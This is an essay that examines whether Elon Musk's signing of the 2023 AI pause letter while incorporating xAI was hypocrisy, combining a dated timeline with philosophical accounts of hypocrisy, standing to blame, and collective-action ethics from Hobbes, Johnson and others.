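# Founding an AGI laboratory after calling for a pause: hypocrisy or a strategy for reform?

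## What did Elon Musk do in 2023, and what is in dispute?

In March 2023 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter, signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. That same month he incorporated an AI company, which he announced in July as xAI. Many people called this hypocrisy. Others replied that it is fair to ask for a rule that binds everyone and still compete until one exists.

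The argument continued in 2026, when Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. His lawyers wanted to bring up the risk of human extinction from AI. According to CNA's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, the judge thought it "ironic" that Musk was creating an AI company despite such risks.

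Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as people, or more so, at most intellectual work. OpenAI (2025), in a court pleading against Musk, defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans and can outperform them at most economically valuable work. McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*, use a less demanding definition, technology that can understand or learn the tasks humans can. A frontier laboratory is an organisation that trains AI models among the most capable of their time. OpenAI was one in early 2023, having released ChatGPT in November 2022 and then, in March 2023, GPT-4, which the letter's drafters used as the benchmark for other models.

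### The pause letter

The letter is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. Its central request was that all AI laboratories immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.

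"Pause Giant AI Experiments" proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Developers would meanwhile help policymakers set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power and make companies liable for the harm their systems cause. The letter expressly did not call for a pause on AI development in general.

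Signing the letter was not a pledge to stop working on AI, so signatories who continued did not break one, whatever else one thinks of their conduct. The institute asked every laboratory to pause at once, and governments to step in if they did not. It did not ask any one company to stop while its rivals continued. But the letter also says that decisions of this weight "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which is awkward for Musk, who was preparing to make some of those decisions himself.

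The letter had more than 1,100 signatories when Fortune (2023) reported it on 29 March, and 27,565 by 5 May. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher who has since named several kinds of hypocrisy about AI, also signed. A few of the early names were false. The Future of Life Institute (2023) explained in an FAQ published on 31 March that people had maliciously added some individuals before the letter was ready, but it vouched for the names at the top of the list. Musk's name is among those, and he has always been open about signing. The Musk Foundation was also a major donor to the institute, according to a Reuters report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Grok This*.

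Other signatories also had AI companies. Emad Mostaque signed as chief executive of Stability AI, which helped create a popular image generator, and Connor Leahy signed as chief executive of Conjecture, another AI laboratory, so anyone reading the list could see what they had at stake. Musk is listed as chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, with no mention of the new company, and his entry was still the same in the copy of 5 May.

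### The order of events

Musk's plans were in the news before the letter existed. On 27 February, the technology news site *The Information* reported that he had been talking to AI researchers about a laboratory to rival OpenAI. *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the 'woke' A.I. company* (Prakash, 2023) recounted the report the next day. Musk had reportedly turned to Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, to lead the project. Babuschkin told *The Information* that it was at an early stage and aimed to improve the reasoning and factual accuracy of language models.

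Musk then incorporated X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, according to the state filing that reporters obtained for The Verge's *Elon Musk founds new AI company called X.AI* (2023). Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* gives the same date and reports that the filing lists Musk as sole director and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, as secretary, and authorizes the company to sell 100 million shares.

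The letter came thirteen days later. It gives no dates for individual signatures, but Musk almost certainly had not agreed to the published text before he registered the company on 9 March, because it uses GPT-4 as its threshold and cites an ABC News article of 16 March about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He could still have discussed the idea of a pause with the institute earlier.

*The Wall Street Journal* was the first news outlet to find the Nevada filing, in mid-April. The same month, the *Financial Times* reported that Musk was sounding out investors in Tesla and SpaceX and had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for the project, according to *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023). On 12 July xAI put up a website listing a team of twelve men, including Musk, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind. The site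 also listed an adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, which warns of existential danger from AI. The company released its first model, Grok, in November.

Musk therefore incorporated xAI before he signed the letter, although people usually say that he called for a pause and then founded a laboratory. Part of the confusion comes from the word "launch". McBride and Metz write that he backed a pause in March and officially launched xAI less than six months later. They are right about the public launch, but readers will still get the wrong idea of when the company began. Other accounts get the order wrong. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a live report on the 2026 trial, says Musk signed the letter "shortly before he incorporated" xAI, but the filing shows that he had already incorporated it.

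Musk was recruiting in February and had a company by 9 March, so he had already taken the first steps towards competing with other laboratories when he asked them to pause in late March. Their refusal therefore cannot have prompted him to start. The usual account suggests that he either joined the race reluctantly after failing to get a pause or changed his mind, and neither explanation fits these dates.

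This does not settle what he intended, because registering a company is cheap and a founder can leave it inactive. If the big laboratories had agreed in April to pause, Musk could have joined them, and his critics would have had much less to criticize. They did not agree, so nobody knows what he would have done.

OpenAI calls the incorporation "clandestine" and says that Musk used the months before July to recruit researchers with the promise of a rival to OpenAI. "Clandestine" is too strong, because newspapers were discussing the project in February and reporters could obtain the filing. But Musk did not announce the company when he signed the letter, and his entry in the list of signatories did not mention it. At the trial, William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked him why he had not disclosed it. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* reports that Musk replied that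 this was "just an open, non-binding letter" which hundreds of others had signed. That description of the letter is accurate, but it does not explain why he did not disclose the company.

### What Musk said at the time

On 16 June, before xAI's launch, Musk said at a technology conference in Paris that he had not thought anyone would actually agree to a pause, but had wanted to say "for the record" that there should be one (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). In November, the month of Grok's release, he similarly said that he had signed the letter knowing the call was futile.

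Few people in the industry would have disagreed with Musk that a pause was unlikely. Mollman collects several reactions from that spring. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the matter "sort of a collective action problem". Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to warn about AI, thought a pause made no sense because the research would continue in China. Aidan Gomez of the start-up Cohere said that nobody could plausibly implement one.

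In an online conversation with two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher, on the evening of 12 July, Musk explained why he had founded xAI. According to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China*, he said that he would pause really advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way". He meant an AI trained to be as curious and truth-seeking as possible, which he expected to favour humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without.

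The explanation fits the dates only if the June remark is sincere. If Musk already believed in February that no pause would ever come, he could have decided to compete on that belief and signed the letter anyway. But then his signature was a gesture, since by his own account he did not expect a pause, and anyone who defends him as a reformer has to point to some effort at reform other than the letter.

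Musk's position on regulation that summer is unclear. In Paris he repeated his call for strong rules and described advanced AI as a risk to the public. Four weeks later he told the two congressmen that government should first study AI for a few years and only then start to oversee it, consulting the companies as it did so. He also said that a self-regulatory body like the film industry's would be useful. This was a much slower approach than the letter's, which called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly.

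He also had the more ordinary aim of competing with other AI companies. In May he told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that AI needed "a significant third horse in the race", Fortune (2023) reported, and two days after the launch he said that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI. Kyle Kosic, who had left OpenAI for xAI, also saw competition as a matter of safety, because he thought the biggest danger of AI was that a couple of companies would monopolise it. In *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026), Krietzberg similarly describes Musk's case as a wish to create a "third option" beside OpenAI and Google.

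### The criticism, and a narrow defence

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and former OpenAI board member, made an early, mild version of the complaint. In July 2023 he told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at people who put their names to such a pause while hurrying their own AI work along. Hoffman was hardly neutral, since he had co-founded an AI start-up himself, Inflection. But he objected to doing both at once, so his complaint still holds once the dates are corrected, unlike a complaint that Musk went back on his word.

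OpenAI gives a harsher account, arguing that the moratorium would have stalled OpenAI while everyone else, above all Musk, caught up. A pleading presents one side's case, so its claims about Musk's motives should be read with caution. But part of the argument doesn't depend on his motives. A ceiling at the level of GPT-4 would have constrained only laboratories at or near that level. X.AI had no model, and it could have hired, bought processors and trained for the whole six months without coming close to the ceiling. Musk was asking others to accept a limit that would have hindered his own company little, if at all. On the other hand, thousands of people with no AI company to protect asked for the same thing, and the ceiling would have held back Google as well as OpenAI if Google had been ready to pass it.

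Pixel Envy sets out, and rejects, a narrow defence of Musk based on the same ceiling. The institute wanted a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Grok appeared seven months later, and xAI itself placed it somewhere between GPT-3.5, the older OpenAI model, and GPT-4, so Grok did not breach the letter's terms.

The point about time is weak. The six months were a minimum, meant for writing safety protocols, and were to run from a pause that never began. Waiting until November meant nothing if nobody had used the interval to write them. The point about capability is much stronger, and is enough by itself, because the signatories had asked only for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. A laboratory could train a weaker model even during the pause without going against their request. This point relies, however, on xAI's own estimate of its model.

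Pixel Envy replies that this defence misses the letter's intent. It argues that someone who really feared a race towards ever-larger and less predictable models would not release a chatbot and advertise its willingness to answer "spicy" questions that other systems refuse. This argument is only moderately strong against Grok, because the letter was not about rude chatbots of middling ability. The stronger objection is to xAI's aim. Musk said in July 2023 that the plan was to build "a good AGI", and no one can do that by staying below GPT-4. Grok stayed within the ceiling because xAI had started late, and the defence would fail as soon as the company caught up.

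### Three readings

The facts above fit at least three accounts of what Musk was doing, and people who argue about him often fail to distinguish them.

The harshest interpretation is that Musk was a hypocrite who demanded restraint from others that he had no intention of showing, and who took credit for concern about AI while preparing to profit from it. The timing supports this interpretation, as does his silence about the company when he signed the letter calling for a pause. How strongly they support it depends on how one defines hypocrisy, since many people fall short of what they recommend, or act on conflicting aims, without being hypocrites.

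Musk's defenders can instead describe his actions as a strategy for reform. They would say the laboratories are stuck in what some writers call an inadequate equilibrium, where all of them would do better to slow down together but none gains by slowing down alone. Someone in that position can consistently ask for a common rule and keep racing until it arrives, perhaps with more influence over the rule than he would have from outside. But he also has to work towards the rule, or the strategy is just an excuse. Musk's signature is weak evidence of such work because he himself considered it futile, so the case for this reading depends mostly on the rest of his record.

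Another possibility is that Musk sincerely worried about AI, but also wanted to beat OpenAI and thought a system under his control would be safer than one under Altman's or Google's. Founders often believe this sort of thing about their companies. On this reading, the letter was an honest statement of what he would have preferred, xAI was a business, and no plan connected the two.

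## What makes someone a hypocrite and not merely inconsistent?

Saying one thing and doing another doesn't by itself make someone a hypocrite, though most people would define hypocrisy that way. Isserow and Klein (2017), in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority*, agree that hypocrites show some such mismatch, but point out that most other people do too. People change their views over the years, or eat chocolate cake after weeks of praising a diet. In 2023 Musk called for a pause while he had a new AI company, so his words and actions didn't match. Whether he was a hypocrite depends on what else hypocrisy requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

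The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two traditions of thought about hypocrisy. In the older one, hypocrites try to mislead or manipulate people by advocating principles that don't reflect their real commitments. In the other, they hold people to standards they don't apply to themselves. Some philosophers trace hypocrisy to a failure to take morality seriously. None of these views has won general agreement. Shea, in *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced*, lists versions of all three among current proposals and thinks each faces serious objections.

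### Hypocrisy as pretence

Crisp and Cowton, in *Hypocrisy and Moral Seriousness*, trace the word "hypocrite" to a Greek verb that meant "to answer", then to speak in dialogue, and so to play a part on the stage. The charge against the Pharisees in Matthew's Gospel followed closely from that last meaning. A hypocrite in this sense is an actor who wants an audience to believe that he holds certain principles, or lives by them, when he doesn't.

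First Things' *What's So Bad About Hypocrisy?* describes a husband who is having an affair and works hard to look faithful. The pretence view distinguishes him from a husband who believes in fidelity, cheats and admits it. Both men have broken the same rule, but only the first keeps trust he has no right to. People seem to resent this in hypocrites, on top of whatever else they have done.

However, some hypocrites don't deceive anyone. A manager may reprimand his staff for being late and openly arrive late himself every morning. *Hypocrisy as Either Deception or Akrasia* (2019) argues that deception explains only some of the cases people call hypocrisy, and that in the rest, people sincerely believe what they preach but lack the will to do it (akrasia is Greek for weakness of will).

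A defender of the pretence view can reply that the manager does deceive people, if not about his hours then about his convictions, because he talks as though punctuality mattered to him when it evidently doesn't. But if punctuality in other people does matter to him, he is sincere, and the defender has to call him unfair rather than hypocritical. O'Brien and Whelan (2022) note this consequence in *Hypocrisy in Politics*. If hypocrisy requires deception, someone who admits the mismatch between his words and his conduct is not a hypocrite. That conflicts with ordinary usage. It also conflicts with Andrew Critch's use of the word, which he applies even to people who openly do what they say should not be allowed.

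### Hypocrisy as an unfair exception

R. Jay Wallace argues in "Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons" (2010) that hypocrisy violates the equality of persons on which morality rests. On his account, everyone has an interest in being protected from moral criticism, and someone who resents a wrongdoer assumes that the wrongdoer has given up this protection by breaking a rule. The critic then owes it to the wrongdoer to give up his own protection for offences of the same kind, which means scrutinising his own record. The hypocrite refuses to do this, and by exposing others to criticism while shielding himself, he treats their interests as less important than his own.

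Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, agree with Wallace about equality but object that his argument seems to work only for blame that reaches its target. Wallace thinks silent hypocritical blame is also objectionable, yet it is hard to see who loses protection when a resentful colleague says nothing. He could reply that people also have an interest in not being blamed silently. Fritz and Miller think a simpler explanation lies in the hypocrite's own dispositions.

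Fritz and Miller imagine that Jeff and Kate both cheat on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and that Jeff then reproaches Kate. If Jeff were remorseful and blamed himself too, the charge of hypocrisy would lose its force, so blaming someone for an offence one has also committed isn't enough to make one a hypocrite. Never having blamed oneself isn't enough either, because a person may have forgotten an old offence and since become someone who would feel guilty if she remembered it. Fritz and Miller therefore define a person as hypocritical about a norm if she is blameworthy for breaking it and is disposed to blame others, but not herself, for breaking it, with nothing to justify the difference.

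From this definition they argue that hypocrites lose the right to blame:

1. A hypocrite is disposed to blame others, but not herself, for breaking some norm.
2. In being so disposed she rejects, at least implicitly, the impartiality of morality where that norm is concerned.
3. The equality of persons entails that impartiality, so she rejects their equality too.
4. But the equality of persons is what gives her, like anyone else, the right to blame.
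5. Whoever rejects the basis of a right forfeits the right, unless it is inalienable. (A son who disowns his family can't come back years later to demand his inheritance.)
6. So she forfeits the right to blame others for breaking that norm.

The philosopher Macalester Bell doubts that hypocrisy, unlike other faults, takes away a person's right to criticise. People also blame one another meanly, pettily and arrogantly, but nobody thinks that an arrogant critic has lost that right. Fritz and Miller reply that an arrogant person may hold herself to the same norm as everyone else, and look down on others because she finds it easy to keep. She doesn't exempt herself, so she doesn't reject the equality on which her right depends.

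This is a good answer to Bell, but the argument has broad implications. Suppose Olivia is infatuated with Paige and blames everyone who lies, including herself, except Paige. By the same reasoning, Olivia loses the right to blame anyone for lying. Fritz and Miller accept this result and deny that it is counterintuitive. Readers who find it hard to believe will probably doubt the second step, which treats a habit of blaming people unequally as a rejection of impartiality. The dispute continues, and *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) answers three further challenges to the claim that hypocrites lose their standing to blame by rejecting moral equality.

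### Hypocrisy as a lack of moral seriousness

Crisp and Cowton think earlier discussions of hypocrisy went wrong by overlooking how many forms it takes. In their view, these forms share a failure to take morality seriously.

This idea is attractive because it covers many kinds of hypocrisy. The unfaithful husband hides what he does and the manager who arrives late doesn't, but both find a moral rule useful, the husband for his reputation and the manager for keeping staff in line. Neither gives the rule much weight when deciding how to act. The idea also covers people who don't lie or claim an exemption, such as someone who signs every petition and never thinks about any of them again.

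Lynch and Fisher (2012), in *Pure Hypocrisy*, object that some hypocrites are sincere and morally serious "all the way down". One might picture a preacher who loses sleep over his parish's sins but has never thought to examine his own. One could reply that he is less serious than he feels, because taking a rule seriously includes noticing that it applies to oneself. That is fair, but it makes "serious" mean little more than "willing to apply the rule to himself", which Wallace, Fritz and Miller already required. Lack of seriousness is more convincing as a description of one sort of hypocrite than as a definition of all hypocrites.

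### Inconsistency without hypocrisy

A change of mind is one of several common kinds of inconsistency that look like hypocrisy from outside. A father refuses his eldest child a phone until she is fourteen, then lets his youngest have one at eleven because he has come to think the rule was silly. He has treated his children differently, but he no longer holds anyone to the old rule. If he still scolded other parents for breaking it, they could reasonably accuse him of hypocrisy.

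Weakness of will is harder to separate from hypocrisy. Fritz and Miller describe Nina, who believes that lying is wrong, lies anyway, and feels awful every time. On their account she isn't a hypocrite when she blames another liar, because she blames herself just as readily. *Hypocrisy as Either Deception or Akrasia*, by contrast, counts such failures of will among the things people mean by "hypocrisy". Even Fritz and Miller allow that if someone keeps lying, that is some reason to doubt that he feels guilty about it.

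Hedging means preparing for the failure of something one wants to succeed. A mother who campaigns to keep the village school open might also put her daughter's name down at the school in the next town. This is not dishonest, and she would hardly object if her neighbours did the same. But a hedge can make the failure it guards against more likely. If enough parents move their children, the village school will close for lack of pupils, and the mother will have helped cause the closure she campaigned against.

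Finally, people compromise under pressure. A vegetarian may roast a turkey once a year because her husband's parents are coming. O'Brien and Whelan argue that liberal democracies depend on such compromises, because people who have to get along with others of very different views agree to positions they don't really endorse. A compromise looks much less like hypocrisy if the person would accept the same excuse from somebody else.

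Musk's defenders have to rely on one of the last two explanations, because a change of mind doesn't fit the dates and weakness of will hardly explains months of recruiting.

### Standing to blame

People who call someone a hypocrite usually mean that he has no business criticising others. Philosophers say he lacks the moral position to do so, which they call "standing to blame".

In May 2003 Zvi Shtauber, then Israel's ambassador to Britain, said on BBC radio that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians. The philosopher G. A. Cohen did not dispute this, but it made him angry. In *Casting the First Stone*, Cohen (2006) tries to explain how one can object to the person making a condemnation without disputing the condemnation itself.

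Cohen's explanation is that condemning someone differs from expressing a moral opinion. His complaint would not have applied if Shtauber had only said that he found the attacks morally appalling. Condemning goes further, and facts about the speaker can disqualify him from doing it. People recognise this when they say that a friend did wrong but that they are in no position to criticise her.

Cohen describes two ways to lose the standing to condemn someone. The first is to have done something similar yourself, which invites the retort "Look who's talking!" In his example, Shapiro asks Goldstein why he missed the club last night, and Goldstein answers that Shapiro missed it twice last week. Goldstein hasn't shown that he was right to stay away, and a member who never misses a meeting could still criticize him. The second way is to share responsibility for the act, which invites the retort "You're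 involved in it yourself." A man who willingly handed over the combination of a safe can't condemn the robber who used it.

Cohen thought that Israel had a "look who's talking" charge to answer, and that Palestinian terrorists and their defenders did too. *Casting the first stone*, a reply that borrows his title, turns the argument on Cohen himself. It argues that his condemnation of Shtauber was groundless and motivated by anger, and that he therefore had no standing to voice it.

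A rival laboratory could make either retort to Musk. It could point to xAI, or say that he helped start the race by co-founding OpenAI, which would be true even if xAI had never existed. The second retort is a rather weak reply to a complaint about GPT-4, because Musk had left OpenAI's board long before.

The retort "look who's talking" is known as *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". It is fair as a challenge to the critic's right to condemn, but it becomes a fallacy when someone concludes from it that the criticism must be false. Kate still cheated on her test, even if Jeff is the one who mentions it. O'Brien and Whelan give the example of a chief medical officer who told the public to stay at home during the pandemic and then travelled to her second home. People could criticise her for the trip, but it didn't show that the lockdown was a bad policy.

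This separation has limits. O'Brien and Whelan accept that hypocrisy may show that what someone advocates is hard to do. They also report Isserow and Klein's stronger suggestion that it can give people a reason to question the speaker's judgement on the matter. This matters most when a claim rests on the speaker's word. Someone whose only reason for believing that AI is dangerous is Musk's word should consider that he founded an AI company. But Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the same letter, and the founding of xAI doesn't make their reasons for wanting a pause any better or worse.

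People who lack the standing to criticize do not always have a duty to keep quiet. Cohen would have wanted even them to speak up if it would save children's lives.

### Blaming people and proposing a rule

Fritz and Miller define blame as a belief that someone has acted wrongly, or that something about them is morally bad, together with a hostile attitude based on that belief, such as resentment or indignation. A person can propose a rule without either the belief or the attitude. A woman who asks the council for a hosepipe ban during a drought, but keeps watering her tomatoes until the ban starts, has blamed nobody, and the ban will apply to her too. If she resents her neighbour for using his sprinkler, she is blaming him, and he may reasonably point out that she is still watering her own plants.

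The arguments about standing are much more relevant to the glare than to the letter to the council. They also concern the breaking of a norm, so an accuser has to say which norm. If the norm is that nobody should train more powerful systems at present, a founder who trains them breaks it. But if it is that all the laboratories should stop together, he can carry on until the others agree without breaking it. The pause letter mostly proposed the second. Its remark about "unelected tech leaders" is closer to a reproach, and a signatory with an unannounced AI company is open to Goldstein's retort.

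The other two accounts reach further, because someone can propose a rule insincerely, or without caring what becomes of it.

### What would make the charge stick

If hypocrisy is a form of pretence, then concealment is evidence of it. Musk's silence about xAI when he signed the letter is weak evidence, because his plans were already in the news. It would be far more damaging if a founder had hidden his reasons for supporting a pause, for example by praising it in public as a safety measure while privately valuing it as a way to hold up his rivals. On this view, a founder who is open about his laboratory and honest about why he wants a pause isn't a hypocrite.

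On the exception account, it would count against the founder if he demanded that rivals stop while he went on, or if he was indignant at them for doing what he does himself. Signing the pause letter is not in itself such a demand. A founder who did make one might say that his case is different because his laboratory is safer. Under Fritz and Miller's strict test, he must have a good reason for treating himself differently and must be responding to that reason, but sincerely believing that he has one isn't enough. So his laboratory must actually be safer, and that must justify the exemption.

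If hypocrisy is a lack of moral seriousness, a founder who called for a pause is a hypocrite if he didn't care whether it happened. Expecting the pause to fail doesn't show indifference, since people often vote for candidates they expect to lose. Musk's remark in Paris that he hadn't thought anyone would agree to a pause shows pessimism, but not by itself indifference. Better evidence of indifference would be that a founder did nothing more for the pause after signing, even when helping would have been easy.

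## May you do what you want the law to forbid everyone to do?

A founder who isn't a hypocrite may still do wrong by building what he wants the law to stop everyone from building. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes dealt with a general form of this problem in *Leviathan* (1651), where he imagines people living without a government, each free to do whatever he thinks will keep him alive. Certain rules would bring them peace, such as keeping promises and giving up the freedom to attack one another. Hobbes calls these rules laws of nature. Everyone would be safer if everyone kept them, but nobody can make the others do so.

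In chapter 15 of Leviathan, Hobbes says that the laws of nature always bind "in foro interno", or in conscience, so a person must always want them to take effect. They bind "in foro externo", or in outward conduct, only where he has enough security that others will keep them too. A man who kept all his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others", and Hobbes thinks that rules meant to preserve people can't require them to ruin themselves.

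Hobbes gives this permission only to someone who is willing to give up his freedom "when others are so too". If that person has good assurance that others will keep the rules and breaks them anyway, he is choosing war. He must also make "an unfeigned and constant endeavour" for peace, so Hobbes does not excuse someone who talks of peace while hoping that the talks fail.

Hobbes therefore offers limited support to a founder who would stop if the other laboratories stopped. He excuses people from restraint because restraint would destroy them. A laboratory that stopped alone might lose its staff and customers, but its owners would survive, and Musk had no AI company to lose before he started one. Musk could answer that everyone's survival is at stake if careless rivals build AGI first, but that is a different argument, and it needs separate evidence about how his own laboratory would affect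 the danger.

### Taxes, schools and salaries

Suppose a woman campaigns for a higher income tax but pays only what she currently owes. Hardly anyone thinks she must send the government the difference. She wants everyone with her income to pay more, and her extra payment alone would do little for public services. In *It's Not My Fault*, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) denies that an act is wrong just because it ought to be illegal. Perhaps the government should raise petrol taxes to reduce driving, he argues, but it doesn't follow that a driver should start paying the extra now, since this would not help solve the problem.

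He is right about that, but some acts ought to be illegal because they are already wrong. Hedberg (2018), in *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, mentions a plantation owner who calls for the abolition of slavery while owning slaves. It would hardly excuse him that the law still allowed it. If he had freed the people he held, they would have been free, whatever other owners did. The taxpayer's cheque, by contrast, would pay for almost none of what she is campaigning for. So whether you may do what you want banned depends a lot on how much good your restraint would do if nobody else joined in.

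Parents who disapprove of private schools but use them are in a harder position than the taxpayer. In *How Not to Be a Hypocrite* (2003), the political philosopher Adam Swift argues that private schools should be abolished because they let parents buy their children an unfair advantage in the competition for university places and jobs. But he thinks a parent who would vote for abolition may sometimes use one, because until the law changes, parents have to choose among the schools that exist, and they may give some extra weight to their own child's interests.

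Swift accepts the excuse that the available state school isn't good enough, for instance because the child would be miserable there or would end up with much less than a fair chance. He does not accept the excuse that a parent wants the best for her child, if that means an edge over other people's children, because abolition is supposed to end that unfairness. A founder could argue that the existing laboratories are dangerously careless, which resembles the excuse Swift accepts but would have to be true. Not wanting to be left behind is closer to the excuse he rejects.

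G. A. Cohen was harder on people like himself in his 2000 book of lectures, *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* He considered the excuses of well-paid people who believe in equality but keep most of their money. They say that anything they gave would be too little to matter, that redistribution is the state's job, or that charity leaves the unequal division of power as it was. Cohen found none of these excuses satisfactory. A gift that barely alters the distribution of wealth can still change the recipient's life, and the state's failure to act doesn't obviously entitle the rich to keep the money. He was more receptive to the complaint that giving alone is a burden, because the giver falls behind his friends and colleagues, and his children fall behind theirs, whereas a tax would lower them all together.

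Cohen's reply about the drop in the ocean also weakens the taxpayer's defence a little. Her cheque to the government may make no noticeable difference, but the same money would help one poor family a great deal. If she cares about the poor and not only about the tax rate, she has some reason to give now. The founder's equivalent is less clear, because keeping a laboratory closed benefits no particular person unless it makes the whole race slower or safer.

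### The driver and the shared pasture

Philosophers have debated a closer case in climate ethics. Everyone who drives adds to global warming, but no single driver's emissions seem to matter, and many drivers want governments to make everybody emit less. Johnson (2003), in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, asks whether someone who understands this may drive a large car that burns a lot of fuel. He borrows a parable from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, in which herders share a pasture. Each herder keeps the whole gain from an extra animal while everyone shares the damage, so together the herders ruin the pasture, though no single herd is big enough to ruin it alone.

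According to Johnson, most people believe that each herder should cut her herd to a size that would be sustainable if all the others did the same, and should do this whatever they actually do. He thinks this is a mistake, for the following reasons:

1. In a tragedy of the commons, no one person's use does any harm. Only the total does.
2. The only reason to cut one's own use alone is therefore to help save the commons.
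3. Nobody can reasonably expect to save it this way, because the others still gain by carrying on and some of them will take whatever a careful user leaves.
4. So nobody has a moral duty to cut her use alone.

Johnson argues that the herder still has a duty to work for a collective agreement. In modern cases this usually means a law or a treaty, with rules and penalties that give everyone reason to expect the others to comply. Once an effective agreement exists, she must keep it, even at some sacrifice and even if she suspects that a few people are cheating. Until then, her duty to work for one is what Johnson, using Kant's term, calls an imperfect duty, meaning that it doesn't specify an exact amount of time or effort.

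Johnson argues that campaigning is less futile than keeping fewer sheep, because other herders' sheep can eat the grass that one herder saves, but other herders can't take the benefit of her organising in the same way. Organisers can also warn people, appeal to their interests and propose means of enforcement, while a herder who only sells a sheep communicates very little.

The hardest objection Johnson considers involves a stoning. People are throwing pebbles onto a pile that is slowly crushing an innocent person. No single pebble hurts him, and no thrower can save him by abstaining alone. Johnson's argument seems to imply that each person is permitted to throw.

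Johnson looks for differences between the pebbles and the pasture. A herder who holds back may lose her livelihood, and other people may use up what she saves, but he allows that these facts mostly make it easier to excuse her for not holding back. He puts most weight on the absence of an agreement. People already accept that they shouldn't contribute to an innocent person's death, whereas a commons problem arises when conduct that used to be harmless becomes dangerous and people haven't yet agreed on a rule. This isn't fully convincing. Throwing the pebble seems wrong because of what is happening to the man under the pile, and it would seem just as wrong in a town that had never discussed the matter.

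Sinnott-Armstrong reaches much the same conclusion as Johnson about a Sunday drive for fun in a car that wastes petrol. The drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming, and he thinks that such an act causes harm only if it is unusual and the person intends the harm. If five people are pushing an occupied car over a cliff and three would be enough, someone who joins them to help kill the occupant does cause harm. A Sunday driver does what millions of others do and means no harm by it, so Sinnott-Armstrong compares him to someone who pours a quart of water into a river that is already in flood. He accepts that it would be better still not to waste the petrol, but he thinks the driver's actual obligation is to get governments to act. He would rather people enjoyed their Sunday drive while working for a law against it than gave up the drive and did nothing more.

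A philosophy teacher's course notes on *It's Not My Fault* raise two good objections. Someone who helps push the car for the exercise, knowing there is a person inside, is surely responsible too, whatever he intends. And if one drive is too small to matter, so presumably is one letter to a politician, which means Sinnott-Armstrong's argument excuses people from political action as well. Johnson's remarks about organising answer only part of this, because most people's organising also has very little effect. The problem is much less serious for someone like Musk, one of the richest and most famous people in the world. If he lobbies for a rule, there is a real chance that it makes a difference, so his duty to lobby is harder to escape than an ordinary driver's.

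Kahn's *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm* gives another reason to expect more from him. Kahn agrees with Johnson that people should seek an agreement, but not only because of a general duty to promote the common good. She argues that people who would otherwise contribute to an aggregative harm must take reasonable precautions against it, including trying to establish a collective solution, so a herder's obligations differ from a bystander's. If Kahn is right, a founder who opens a laboratory during a race he considers dangerous takes on an obligation to help end the race that he didn't have in the same form before.

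### Must conduct match the cause?

Marion Hourdequin, a philosopher at Colorado College, replied to Johnson in a 2010 article, *Climate, Collective Action and Individual Ethical Obligations*. She agrees with him that individuals should work for a political solution, but argues that a person of integrity brings her private conduct into line with her politics. Hedberg quotes her as calling it "odd and morally problematic" for a climate activist to be careless about her own emissions.

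Hourdequin gives two reasons for valuing this kind of unity. People whose commitments conflict tend to be uncomfortable, so recommending such a life is unrealistic. Other people also judge whether someone means what she says by how she acts. When a politician makes green speeches but lives lavishly, voters wonder whether he believes the speeches and may take the cause less seriously.

Hedberg defends a version of the argument, but holds that people who already do all that can reasonably be expected of them for the climate needn't also cut their own emissions. Al Gore may fly around the country to warn people about climate change, because his effort could prevent far more emissions than the flights cause. Hedberg even excuses an activist who ignores her own emissions because attending to them would take time from her campaign.

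A founder might say that owning a laboratory gives him influence over the rules, just as flying lets Gore give his talks. The comparison works only if the founder uses that influence, because Gore would not have this excuse if he flew to a city and gave no talk.

It is also unclear which commitment a person's conduct has to match. A driver who is committed to lower emissions doesn't act on that commitment when she takes a joyride. But if she wants a tax that makes everyone drive less, she can go for a drive and pay the tax when it comes. Hourdequin could reply that she presumably wants the tax because she worries about the climate, and that it would be strange if this worry never affected anything else she did. This reply is good when restraint is easy, but weaker when restraint demands a large sacrifice and achieves nothing, because then even a sincere worry about the climate gives her little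 reason to hold back.

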